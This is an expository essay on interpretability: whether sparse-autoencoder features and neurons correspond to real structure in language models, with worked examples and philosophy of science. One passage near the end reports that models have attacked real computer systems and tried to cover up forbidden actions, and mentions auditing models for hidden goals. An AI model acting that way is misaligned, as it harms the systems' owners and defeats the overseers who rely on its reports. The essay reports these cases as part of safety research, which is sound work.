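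Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (1, 1). A text in which "cat" has strength 2 and "happy" has strength 1 gives the activation (3, 1). Weights of (1, −1) recover the strength of "cat", since 3 − 1 = 2, and weights of (0, 1) recover the strength of "happy". Neither result depends on the strength of the other feature, even though the two features' vectors are not at right angles. "The cat direction" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean the vector that adds "cat" to an activation, (1, 0), or the vector that reads its strength, (1, −1).

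When there are more features than neurons, the readings can no longer all be exact, but they can be close. Garg and colleagues suppose that at most k of m features are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Linear probes need more, between roughly (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the width needed when any decoding method is allowed and roughly quadruples it for linear probes. The required width grows much more slowly with m, since even squaring m only doubles log m. A layer could therefore hold far more features than it has neurons, although these results do not establish that training uses this capacity.

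### When a sparse description is unique

Realists usually combine linearity and superposition in one equation:

x = Dz + error

Here x is the activation vector, and D is a matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The vector z, called the code for x, lists the strengths of the features, most of which are zero. The error is the part of x that the features don't explain. When D has more columns than x has coordinates, infinitely many codes give the same x, so sparsity is needed to identify the right one.

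Take a layer with two neurons and three features, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71)

If only one feature can be active at a time, every activation lies on one of three lines that meet only at the origin, so we can always tell which feature is active and how strongly. The point (1, 1), for instance, must be √2 × d₃. If two features can be active at once, (1, 1) could also be d₁ + d₂. Both codes reproduce the activation exactly, so we can't tell from the activation alone whether the third feature is active or the first two are.

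We might prefer the code with fewer features, but this is only a rule for choosing, and the network may have used two. The rule also doesn't help when two codes use the same number of features. For example, the activation (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 × d₃.

The general condition uses the spark of D, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, gives the zero vector. In the example, the spark is 3, because no two columns are dependent but d₁ + d₂ − √2 × d₃ = 0. Suppose two different codes, each using at most k features, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero strengths, and the matching columns, weighted by those strengths, would add up to zero. This is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k, so codes with at most k features are then unique. With a spark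 of 3, the condition holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2. Since any d + 1 vectors of length d are dependent, the condition can hold only if k is at most half the number of neurons.

When the activations contain errors, uniqueness is not enough, and the directions must also be far apart. In the example, the point (1, 0.40) is closest to the line along d₁, while (1, 0.43) is closest to the line along d₃, so a tiny error can change which feature we think is active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists low coherence, meaning little overlap between any two directions, as one condition that makes codes recoverable from noisy data. It adds that it is poorly understood whether the directions sparse autoencoders learn meet such conditions. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in large language models. They describe work that fine-tunes a model together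 with its sparse autoencoder to keep the directions nearly at right angles. This makes the codes easier to identify, but it changes the model, so it doesn't tell us whether the original had a unique set of features.

### What the best possible network would learn

So far we have assumed that we know D. Theorems about training address the more basic question of whether a network has to represent certain variables at all. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) considers data produced by a list of hidden variables, s, such as the position and size of an object in an image. These variables determine the input through some reversible function, and the probability of each label through scores W\*s, where W\* is a fixed matrix. The network converts the input into d activations, h(s), and then multiplies these by a matrix U to get its own scores.

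The important comparison is between d and r, the rank of W\*, which is the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the labels. For example, if there are three variables but the labels depend only on s₁ + s₂ and on s₃, then r = 2.

When d is at least r, the network can match the true probabilities exactly. To do so, its scores must equal the true scores up to a constant that has no effect on the probabilities, so Uh(s) = W\*s once we remove the constant. The true scores are linear in the variables, so the part of the activations that affects the output must be linear in them too. Zhou and Klindt prove that every optimal network therefore has the form

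h(s) = As + ν(s), with UA = W\*

where A is a matrix and ν(s) is a part of the activation that U ignores. The network has recovered the variables that matter for the labels, but only up to linear mixing. One neuron might carry s₁ + s₂ and another s₁ − s₂, with no neuron for either variable on its own.

When the width d is less than r, a network can no longer recover the variables up to linear mixing, and the best network generally distorts them nonlinearly. Zhou and Klindt tested this in simulations with r = 8 and widths from 2 to 10. Below a width of 8, nonlinear networks matched the true probabilities better than linear ones. At widths of 8 and above, both matched them almost perfectly.

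To recover the individual variables, they need further conditions, which they supply in two different ways.

| Width | Further conditions | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to r and to the number of variables | The variables and activations are never negative, the variables follow a particular distribution within each class, and the network uses the smallest activations that still give the best predictions | Each neuron carries one variable |
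| At least r, but possibly less than the number of variables | At most k variables are active at once, and the matrix that compresses them in the true process has a spark greater than 2k | Each variable, by finding the sparse code |

The second row covers superposition, since the layer can have fewer neurons than there are variables. The three directions above are a small example, in which three variables are compressed into two numbers and can be recovered if only one is active at a time. But the theorem guarantees a unique sparse code only for a given matrix A, and researchers studying a real network must also learn A. In the simulations, a supervised method recovered the variables almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which had to find the directions without supervision, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did worse when more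 were active.

### How far the theorems apply to language models

These results support the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. Under the stated conditions, some features have to be linear because of the task and the training, not because of how a researcher analyses the network. The results don't support the strong version, because the part of the activation that doesn't affect U's output can be arbitrarily nonlinear, and a layer that is too narrow generally has to be nonlinear.

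It is also unclear whether language models meet the theorem's conditions. The proof applies to activations that a matrix converts directly into scores, which in a transformer are those in the last layer. Many of the features that interest researchers, including refusal, come from intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues make the same objection to earlier theorems of this form, which other researchers have used to justify claims about intermediate layers. The width condition may fail even in the last layer, because its vectors are much shorter than the list of token scores and we do not know how many dimensions the true scores for human language would need. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible network.

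The hardest assumption to check is that a sparse set of true variables underlies the data. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap in their account and suspect that it may be a philosophical question that neither data nor theory can settle. For instance, it is hard to say whether map coordinates or a distance and an angle "produced" a sentence about Paris. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that no theorem yet establishes that the features researchers recover are the unique and complete set inside a model.

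Researchers can identify some facts about a network without assuming anything about hidden variables in the world. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) treat the layers of a transformer as successive moments in time. They describe the activation at each layer by a list of functions, chosen so that multiplying the list by a matrix and adding a term for information from other tokens gives the list at the next layer. The matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it ​preserves or reverses, do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Dhor and Chen prove that the error in estimating them from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so four times as much data halves the error. Measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base agreed with this rate.

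This gives realists a property of the model that doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of coordinates, but not a list of features with meanings. Dhor and Chen also tested the directions that go with the eigenvalues on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. These directions predicted the effects of removing parts of the activation better than random directions, but worse than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. They conclude that the part of the model they can identify differs from the part people can read.

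### The no-miracles argument

No theorem settles whether features exist in the model before anyone finds them, but realists can argue from predictive success. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that scientific theories make so many accurate predictions that it would be a miracle if they were far from true. On this view, the best explanation for their success is that the theories are approximately right and that the things they posit, such as electrons, exist.

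Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to interpretability in two steps. First, neural networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be surprising if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world, so they conclude that trained networks contain real explanatory structure. Second, they apply the same reasoning to the researcher's account of a network. If the account accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the researcher thinks they do, it would be a strange coincidence if the network actually worked quite differently. They conclude that we should be realists about features, understood as variables in the network's computation.

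This requires much more than a direction that changes the model's replies when someone steers along it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a successful account explains how a small network does modular arithmetic, the kind of addition used on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They acknowledge that other accounts do less well at individual layers, and that researchers' tests may be too weak to support the conclusion.

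How strongly passing a test supports an account also depends on how many wrong accounts would pass. Suppose researchers consider 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are right. If all the right ones pass and so do 5% of the wrong ones, or 495, then only 100 of the 595 passing accounts (17%) are right. If only 0.1% of the wrong ones passed, about 91% of the passing accounts would be right. Sparse autoencoders propose features by the million, so a test that a few per cent of wrong interpretations would pass is not very informative.

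The standard reply to Putnam, which Larry Laudan made famous in 1981, is that successful theories have often posited things that don't exist. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel described light as waves in an aether, a substance supposed to fill all of space. His theory implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round object's shadow. Experimenters confirmed this, but physicists later gave up the aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves use the aether as an example of something unreal that would disqualify an explanation that relied on it.

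A realist can answer that Fresnel's success came from the mathematics of waves, which physicists kept, and depended little on the aether. Interpretability researchers are also in a better position than Fresnel was, since they can change any activation and see what happens, whereas nobody could remove the aether from a room. This defence is reasonable, but it justifies belief only in the parts of an account that are needed for its success, and these may not include a particular list of features.

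The example with three directions shows how this can happen. The codes √2 × d₃ and d₁ + d₂ both give the activation (1, 1), and the later layers receive only the activation. Both codes therefore lead to the same predictions about what the network does next, and predicting the model's reply correctly can't favour one over the other. So the argument doesn't establish that there is a unique correct account, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that there is.

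Realists can still look for a difference elsewhere in the network. One neuron in an earlier layer might have written (1, 1) in a single step, or two neurons might have written (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately, in response to different words in the prompt. Either finding would give a reason to prefer one code. But if researchers examined the whole network and found nothing that favoured either, realists would have to claim that one code is correct for reasons nobody could detect, or accept that the choice between them is only a choice of description.

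## The view that inferred features are products of the method

Every inferred feature, not just the choice between two equally good codes, may be a matter of description. On this view, the network computes activations and researchers group them into features, much as people group stars into constellations. The bright stars of Cassiopeia look close together from Earth, but one is about ten times as far away as another. Sailors can still use the constellation to find north, and features could likewise be useful even if the grouping comes from researchers rather than the network.

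If this view is right, calling the refusal feature latent describes its place in a researcher's model of the activations. Better access would not reveal the feature, because there would be nothing to find beyond the activations and their effects.

### Using features without believing in them

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a similar attitude, constructive empiricism, toward science in general. He argued that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. To accept a theory, a scientist only has to believe that it is empirically adequate. An engineer can therefore use the theory of electrons to design a television without believing or denying that electrons exist.

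Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people could perceive it with their unaided senses. The moons of Jupiter qualify because an astronaut could go and look at them, but electrons don't. By this standard activations are also unobservable, since they are electrical states of a chip. To apply constructive empiricism to interpretability, we have to treat recorded activations and replies as the observable facts instead. This seems reasonable because nobody in this debate doubts the recorded numbers.

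A sparse autoencoder's dictionary would then be empirically adequate if it gave correct results about the activations and about what the model does when someone changes them. A researcher could use a direction labelled "refusal" to predict which prompts the model will refuse, and steer along it to make refusals rarer, without believing that the model contains a refusal feature. The claim that the dictionary is empirically adequate could still turn out to be false, because it covers all the observable facts, including the model's replies to prompts that nobody has run.

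Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the method had established. For example, activation patching can establish that a change inside the model alters its behaviour, but papers describe the result with stronger verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's young terminology, not to unreliable findings. A constructive empiricist would accept the findings without the stronger reading.

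Van Fraassen also had an answer to the no-miracles argument. Scientists abandon theories that fail, so the theories still in use are successful whether or not they are true. Interpretability researchers select directions in a similar way. A large sparse autoencoder has millions of them, and researchers write about those with clear labels and striking effects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge direction, so it is no surprise that these work. This selection explains why researchers have directions that passed earlier tests, but not why one of them should go on to pass new tests of a different kind, which is the sort of success that impresses realists.

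### The same reconstruction from different codes

Constructive empiricism concerns what researchers need to believe. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that an autoencoder finds the network's own features. An autoencoder has an encoder, r, which turns an activation x into a code, and a decoder, q, which turns the code back into an activation. The reconstruction is therefore q(r(x)). Joshi and colleagues show why remixing the code makes no difference to it. Take any invertible function a and build a second autoencoder, whose encoder applies r and then undoes a, and whose decoder applies a and then q. Its reconstruction is

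q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

This is the same as before for every activation, but the code is now a⁻¹(r(x)) instead of r(x).

Suppose one autoencoder encodes the activation (2, 1) as its two coordinates, 2 and 1. A second autoencoder uses the directions u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2. Its code is about 2.12 and 0.71, because 2.12u + 0.71v = (1.5 + 0.5, 1.5 − 0.5) = (2, 1). Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly. If the first code had one number for speech and another for music, each number in the second would mix the two. Reconstruction accuracy therefore can't justify preferring the unmixed code or calling one of its numbers "speech".

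### How a sparsity penalty chooses

Sparse autoencoders avoid a complete tie by adding a penalty. Training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths in the code)

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. The strengths here are never negative. Unlike the reconstruction, their sum changes when we remix the code. For the activation (2, 1), the original axes give a sum of 3 and the directions u and v give 2.83, so the remixed code does better. For (2, 0), the original axes give 2 and the remixed code gives 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, so the original does better. Which directions have the lower penalty overall depends on which activations are common in the data. Even the scale needs a convention. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so developers usually fix the length of the directions at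 one.

Suppose a layer produces the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often. The table gives the penalty for each activation with the two axes alone, and with the two axes plus the direction (1, 1)/√2.

| Activation | Two axes | Two axes and (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Sum | 4 | 3.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three activations exactly. The larger one has the lower penalty because it can code (1, 1) with a single strength of √2, so training will tend to include the third direction if the dictionary is large enough.

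A sparse autoencoder can learn a direction for a combination of features whether or not the network treats that combination as a unit. Suppose networks A and B both produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In network A, one neuron in the next layer reads the first coordinate and another reads the second. Network B has the same two neurons and a third, which computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The third neuron responds only to the combination, since its activation is 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 1 for (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder trained in the same way on each network's activations will learn the same dictionary, because the activations are identical. That dictionary includes the direction (1, 1)/√2, which corresponds to something only network B detects.

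Nobody has shown that language models meet the conditions for a unique sparse code. Joshi and colleagues conclude that sparsity is a useful guide but doesn't guarantee the right answer, because many different sparse dictionaries can do about equally well on the training objective.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

This example fits a distinction that researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have drawn between features of the activations, which help to describe the pattern of points in activation space, and features of the model, which the model's own computations use.

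Suppose the first coordinate above indicates that something is tall and the second that it is spotted. A street lamp gives (1, 0), a ladybird gives (0, 1), and a giraffe gives (1, 1). The dictionary's third direction is active only on texts about giraffes, so anyone who looked at those texts would label it "giraffe". The label would be accurate, and the direction would be a genuine feature of the activations. But the next layer of network A responds separately to tall things and to spotted things, and nothing in it responds specifically to giraffes.

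The learned features also depend on the training text. A giraffe direction reduces the penalty by 2 − 1.41 = 0.59 for each text about a giraffe, so when a dictionary has room for only a few more directions, training will favour the combinations that occur most often. A dictionary trained on zoo leaflets might include a giraffe direction, but that direction would not reduce the penalty for a dictionary trained on legal contracts, even if the activations came from the same model.

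Networks A and B differ in their weights, and some researchers now decompose weights instead of activations. They look for components that meet a criterion: for any input, they can remove any combination of the components that the input doesn't need. This ties the description more closely to what the network computes. But researchers chose this criterion too, and someone who thinks features are products of the method can ask why the network's own parts should satisfy it.

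### Why a catalogue of features may not describe the model

Lewis Smith, whose 2024 post separated the weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis, also criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis. This combines the strong version with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe a model completely. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders himself, thought the evidence for the weak version was good but doubted that such a catalogue would be a complete description.

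A larger dictionary of features can describe a model less well than a smaller one. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes. An autoencoder with nine directions could learn one for each combination, such as "red triangle". If the model's directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the sparsity penalty for a coloured shape is 2 with the six directions and 1.41 with the nine. Training would therefore favour the nine, although they hide that the model handles colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one direction for every training example. Smith compares this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own name, and so loses the system that relates numbers to each other.

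Smith also doubts that every variable in a computation has a meaning outside it. A program may use a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone who looked only at the texts on which it was active might never work out its purpose.

Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing any representation of it. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small dispositions, none of which represents the rule for knights. Explicit representations also can't explain everything, because if a model recognises Arabic by means of an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how it recognises when to activate that feature. The explanation must eventually end in computation that doesn't use a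 further representation. Smith suggests that the computation may come first and that features may sometimes be a by-product of it.

Smith later thought the post had been too cautious and that its title should have called the hypothesis wrong. By then he believed that the regress probably always refuted versions in which every direction has a readable meaning. He found the claim that networks compute with directions whose meaning is left open more defensible, though still doubtful. He also thought that researchers had moved towards using sparse autoencoders to explore and approximate a model, and no longer expected them to recover its true variables. A realist could accept most of this, because Smith argues that a network may not be organised as a list of readable features, and there would still be many facts about how it is organised.

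### Whether features are the parts of meanings

Philosophers of language have a related dispute about where words get their meanings. Holists think a word's meaning comes partly from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they learn from text alone and place words with similar meanings near each other. The rival view is that meanings are built from basic parts, so that "king" might combine male, royal and leader. Sparse autoencoders appear to support this second view, since they rewrite a word's activation as a sum of features with readable labels. The parts could also vary with context, so a model might remove "dangerous" and add "cuddly" for a toy lion.

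Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers an argument that the features must be parts of the meaning because the autoencoder reproduces the activation by adding them up. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the columns would be identical, and we could put together many different words from a common stock. The columns would be real parts of the printed sheets, but they would reflect the font and the way we cut the paper, and would have nothing to do with meaning.

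As Grindrod accepts, many dictionary features, unlike strips of paper, have labels that make sense. This is some evidence that the features are connected with meaning, but it is weaker than it looks because people are good at finding meanings. Joshi and colleagues give the example of topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, where labels can impose a meaning on arbitrary groups.

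The features Grindrod examines also look unlike basic parts of meanings. In a small one-layer model, only four features were noticeably active for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Their labels concerned the word "grow", the ending "-ing", words that lead to "me" or "I", and verbs to do with the body. The first contributes most, but it is a feature for the word itself and so is hardly a part of the meaning of "grow". A random sample of 25 features from Gemma-2-2B included ones for roofing materials, air conditioning and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Researchers have also trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features. Such a dictionary has more features than the language has words, so nothing in its training favours a small stock of basic meanings.

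Grindrod concludes that holism survives, provided that the features are countable. This kind of holism ties a word's meaning to its neighbours rather than to its position in a particular space, so two spaces with different numbers of dimensions can represent the same meanings. This fits the remixing argument, because rotating the axes, as with u and v above, changes the numbers in the code but not the distances between activations. Stretching one axis does change the distances, however, so a holist still has to choose a measure of distance.

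Holism about meaning could be true even if dictionary features are real. A model might well use a feature for the word "grow" in its computation, whether or not that feature is part of what the word means.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Some teams have changed their aims without settling these questions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announce that their team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tractable and chosen because success on them should help with the real problem. These tasks include working out a model's hidden goal, as in the auditing games, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They recommend trying simple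 methods first, including prompting, steering and probes, and designing complicated ones only when these fail.

Nanda explains the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and at first judged them by how well they reconstructed a model in interpretable terms. That gave the team a number to improve, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of the year. Things changed when the team stopped asking whether it was on track to find a complete interpretable decomposition. In another project he describes, simply taking the difference between a model's activations on two prompts eventually worked.

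Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives several practical reasons, including that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has to investigate why.

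Neither team's decision is good evidence that features are products of the method, because a team can give up on a complete decomposition when it would take too long or when partial knowledge is enough. Lindsey also writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which suggests there is something inside the model to find out. Constructive empiricists and pragmatists both judge a feature by what people can do with it, but a realist can do the same.

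### Partial methods and rival structures

Realists reply that a method can be partial without inventing what it finds. A fishing net with wide holes catches only large fish, but it doesn't create them. A dictionary could likewise miss most of a model's features and still contain some genuine ones. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of the older goal, gives some evidence of partial success in networks trained to have few connections. Researchers isolated small circuits in these networks by replacing all activations outside each circuit with their averages, and the circuits were often simple enough for a person to understand fully in a day. Neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model were generally much harder to interpret. So researchers don't find readable parts wherever they look, as they might if they were supplying all the readability themselves.

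The comparison with a net is not quite right, because a net only selects fish, while the method can also combine features. In network A, the giraffe direction combines two features that the network handles separately. Realists therefore need a way to tell such combinations from units that the network uses. Here they can compare the next layer's response to (1, 1) with its responses to (1, 0) and (0, 1). In network A, the response to (1, 1) is the sum of the other two, while in network B a further neuron becomes active. Whether the next layer detects the combination is thus a fact about the network that doesn't depend on the choice of penalty. The view that features are products of the method is strongest for dictionaries learned from activations alone, and much weaker once researchers test how the network uses the features.

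Joshi and colleagues give the pragmatists a different reply, arguing that success on a proxy task generalises only if it rules out rival structures that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the real task. Suppose the proxy task is to pick out the giraffe from the street lamp and the ladybird. Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the street lamp and the ladybird both score 0.71 and the giraffe scores 1.41, so a detector with a cut-off of 1 makes no mistakes. But a skyscraper with the activation (2, 0) also scores 1.41, so the detector would misclassify it as a giraffe. A detector that required both coordinates to be above 0.5 would do equally well on the proxy task and classify the skyscraper correctly. The proxy results alone give no reason to trust one detector more than the other.

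Similar failures occur in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed, and other work in which edits to a model stopped holding when the question was reworded. They attribute the probe failures to training data that did not determine which features should generalise, rather than to the autoencoders.

A constructive empiricist can accept nearly all of this, since a claim of empirical adequacy already covers skyscrapers. Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability concerns what researchers can recover, not what entities exist. They also think that how much uniqueness a researcher needs depends on the task. Sorting inputs into two classes requires knowing the code only up to an affine remixing, which mixes the coordinates linearly and adds constants, because a straight boundary between the classes stays straight. Steering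 may need only the right subspace, without particular axes inside it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates. A team could therefore build a reliable refusal classifier from either of two codes related by such a remixing, without knowing which of them, if either, lists the model's own features.

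## Whether recorded neurons are enough

Researchers have to choose between codes when they pick the directions themselves, but not when they study neurons, because the network's design fixes each neuron's direction and a hook can log its activation exactly. If researchers could also tell what each neuron means, they might not need sparse autoencoders or any other way of inferring features. Many had given up on interpreting individual neurons by 2023, but several papers from 2026 argue that they gave up too early.

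### Why researchers moved away from neurons

One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated meanings. Nick Cammarata, who helped make this example famous, gives two discouraging ratings of neurons in language models from 2023 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, which counted a neuron if a short explanation by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in its activation.

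*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons why the field moved on. Networks seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, which was the usual explanation for them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. One is that features lie at right angles to each other but are not aligned with individual neurons. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the direction for French text is (0.6, 0.8) while the direction for computer code is (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron then has an activation of 0.6 on French and 0.8 on code, so it appears to have two unrelated meanings, although the layer has only as many features as neurons.

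### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons with an attribution method on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the top-ranked neurons on 40 other pairs.

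The researchers replaced the activations of all neurons outside the circuit with their averages and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. They also averaged the neurons in the circuit and left the rest alone, which should leave the model with almost no preference. Suppose the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, a model with every neuron averaged has no preference, and the circuit alone prefers "are" by 3.8 points. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. Neurons gave circuits as small and faithful as those from sparse autoencoders, which earlier comparisons had favoured.

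They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Attribution identified 257 neurons for this question. The researchers chose 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

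This is good evidence that some neurons have effects that fit a simple label. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers selected only 23 of the 257 neurons, partly for their descriptions. Arora and colleagues themselves think a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The claim that most neurons have one job

Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026, makes a much broader claim. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. It reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Many recent models have gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums after passing the first through a nonlinear function. If the first sum is 2, the function turns it into about 1.76, so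 the activation is about 5.3 when the second sum is 3 and about −5.3 when it is −3. Large positive and large negative activations can occur on quite different texts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it grows during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that he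 later clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

The blogger thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*, a round-up of reactions, that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The model, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood all differ. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way (2 × √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.04), so it can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. The change in standard can explain at least part of it, because a neuron may have one recognisable theme even if no short explanation predicts half of the variation in its activation.

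Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Looking at examples is unlikely to settle the objection, because a clever enough person can find something in common between almost any two things. A better test is whether the proposed meaning predicts new cases. "V shape" does well on this test, unlike "cats and cars", because it predicts a response to the corner of a pool table. The audit's 90% figure would be more convincing if each proposed job had passed a test like this.

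Evidence also suggests that one short label often leaves out part of what a neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks down the texts that activate a neuron into themes, groups the themes, and revises its explanation by checking it against the neuron's activations. Its explanations matched the activations significantly better than single-pass explanations did, and it found several meanings in neurons where single-pass methods had missed them.

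### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They also work at Goodfire, and Cammarata is one of them, so the company is reporting on its own work. The model they study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token.

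On each run of the model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations of neurons in the experts. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability given to the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. So on any one text, a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's performance, although an average over many texts could hide more serious damage to particular tasks. The result doesn't show that the model could manage without 92.2% of its neurons, because a neuron whose activation is weak on one text may be strong on another.

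They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model that read only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a judge could do well with the description "Colorado" even if the neuron responded to every state in the western United States. To rule this out, a researcher would need to test passages about Utah and Wyoming. The study discusses a Colorado neuron with a second mode for "tornado", which is so rare that leaving it out of the description would hardly affect the accuracy. Both words end in "ado", so it is debatable whether the neuron has two meanings or one.

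The simulation test is harder. Researchers remove a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, then put back activations that another model has guessed from the neuron's description and measure how much of the damage this repairs. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if at most 80 out of 100 units of damage could be repaired, the guesses would repair about 58. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would probably not be enough to do this.

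Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also limit their main claims to strong activations, since neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Two studies from Anthropic and its fellowship programme support parts of this account with other methods and models, though neither repeats the measurements above. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, networks that learn to imitate an MLP using a sparse set of features. On a test of how easy it is to distinguish the texts that activate each unit, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

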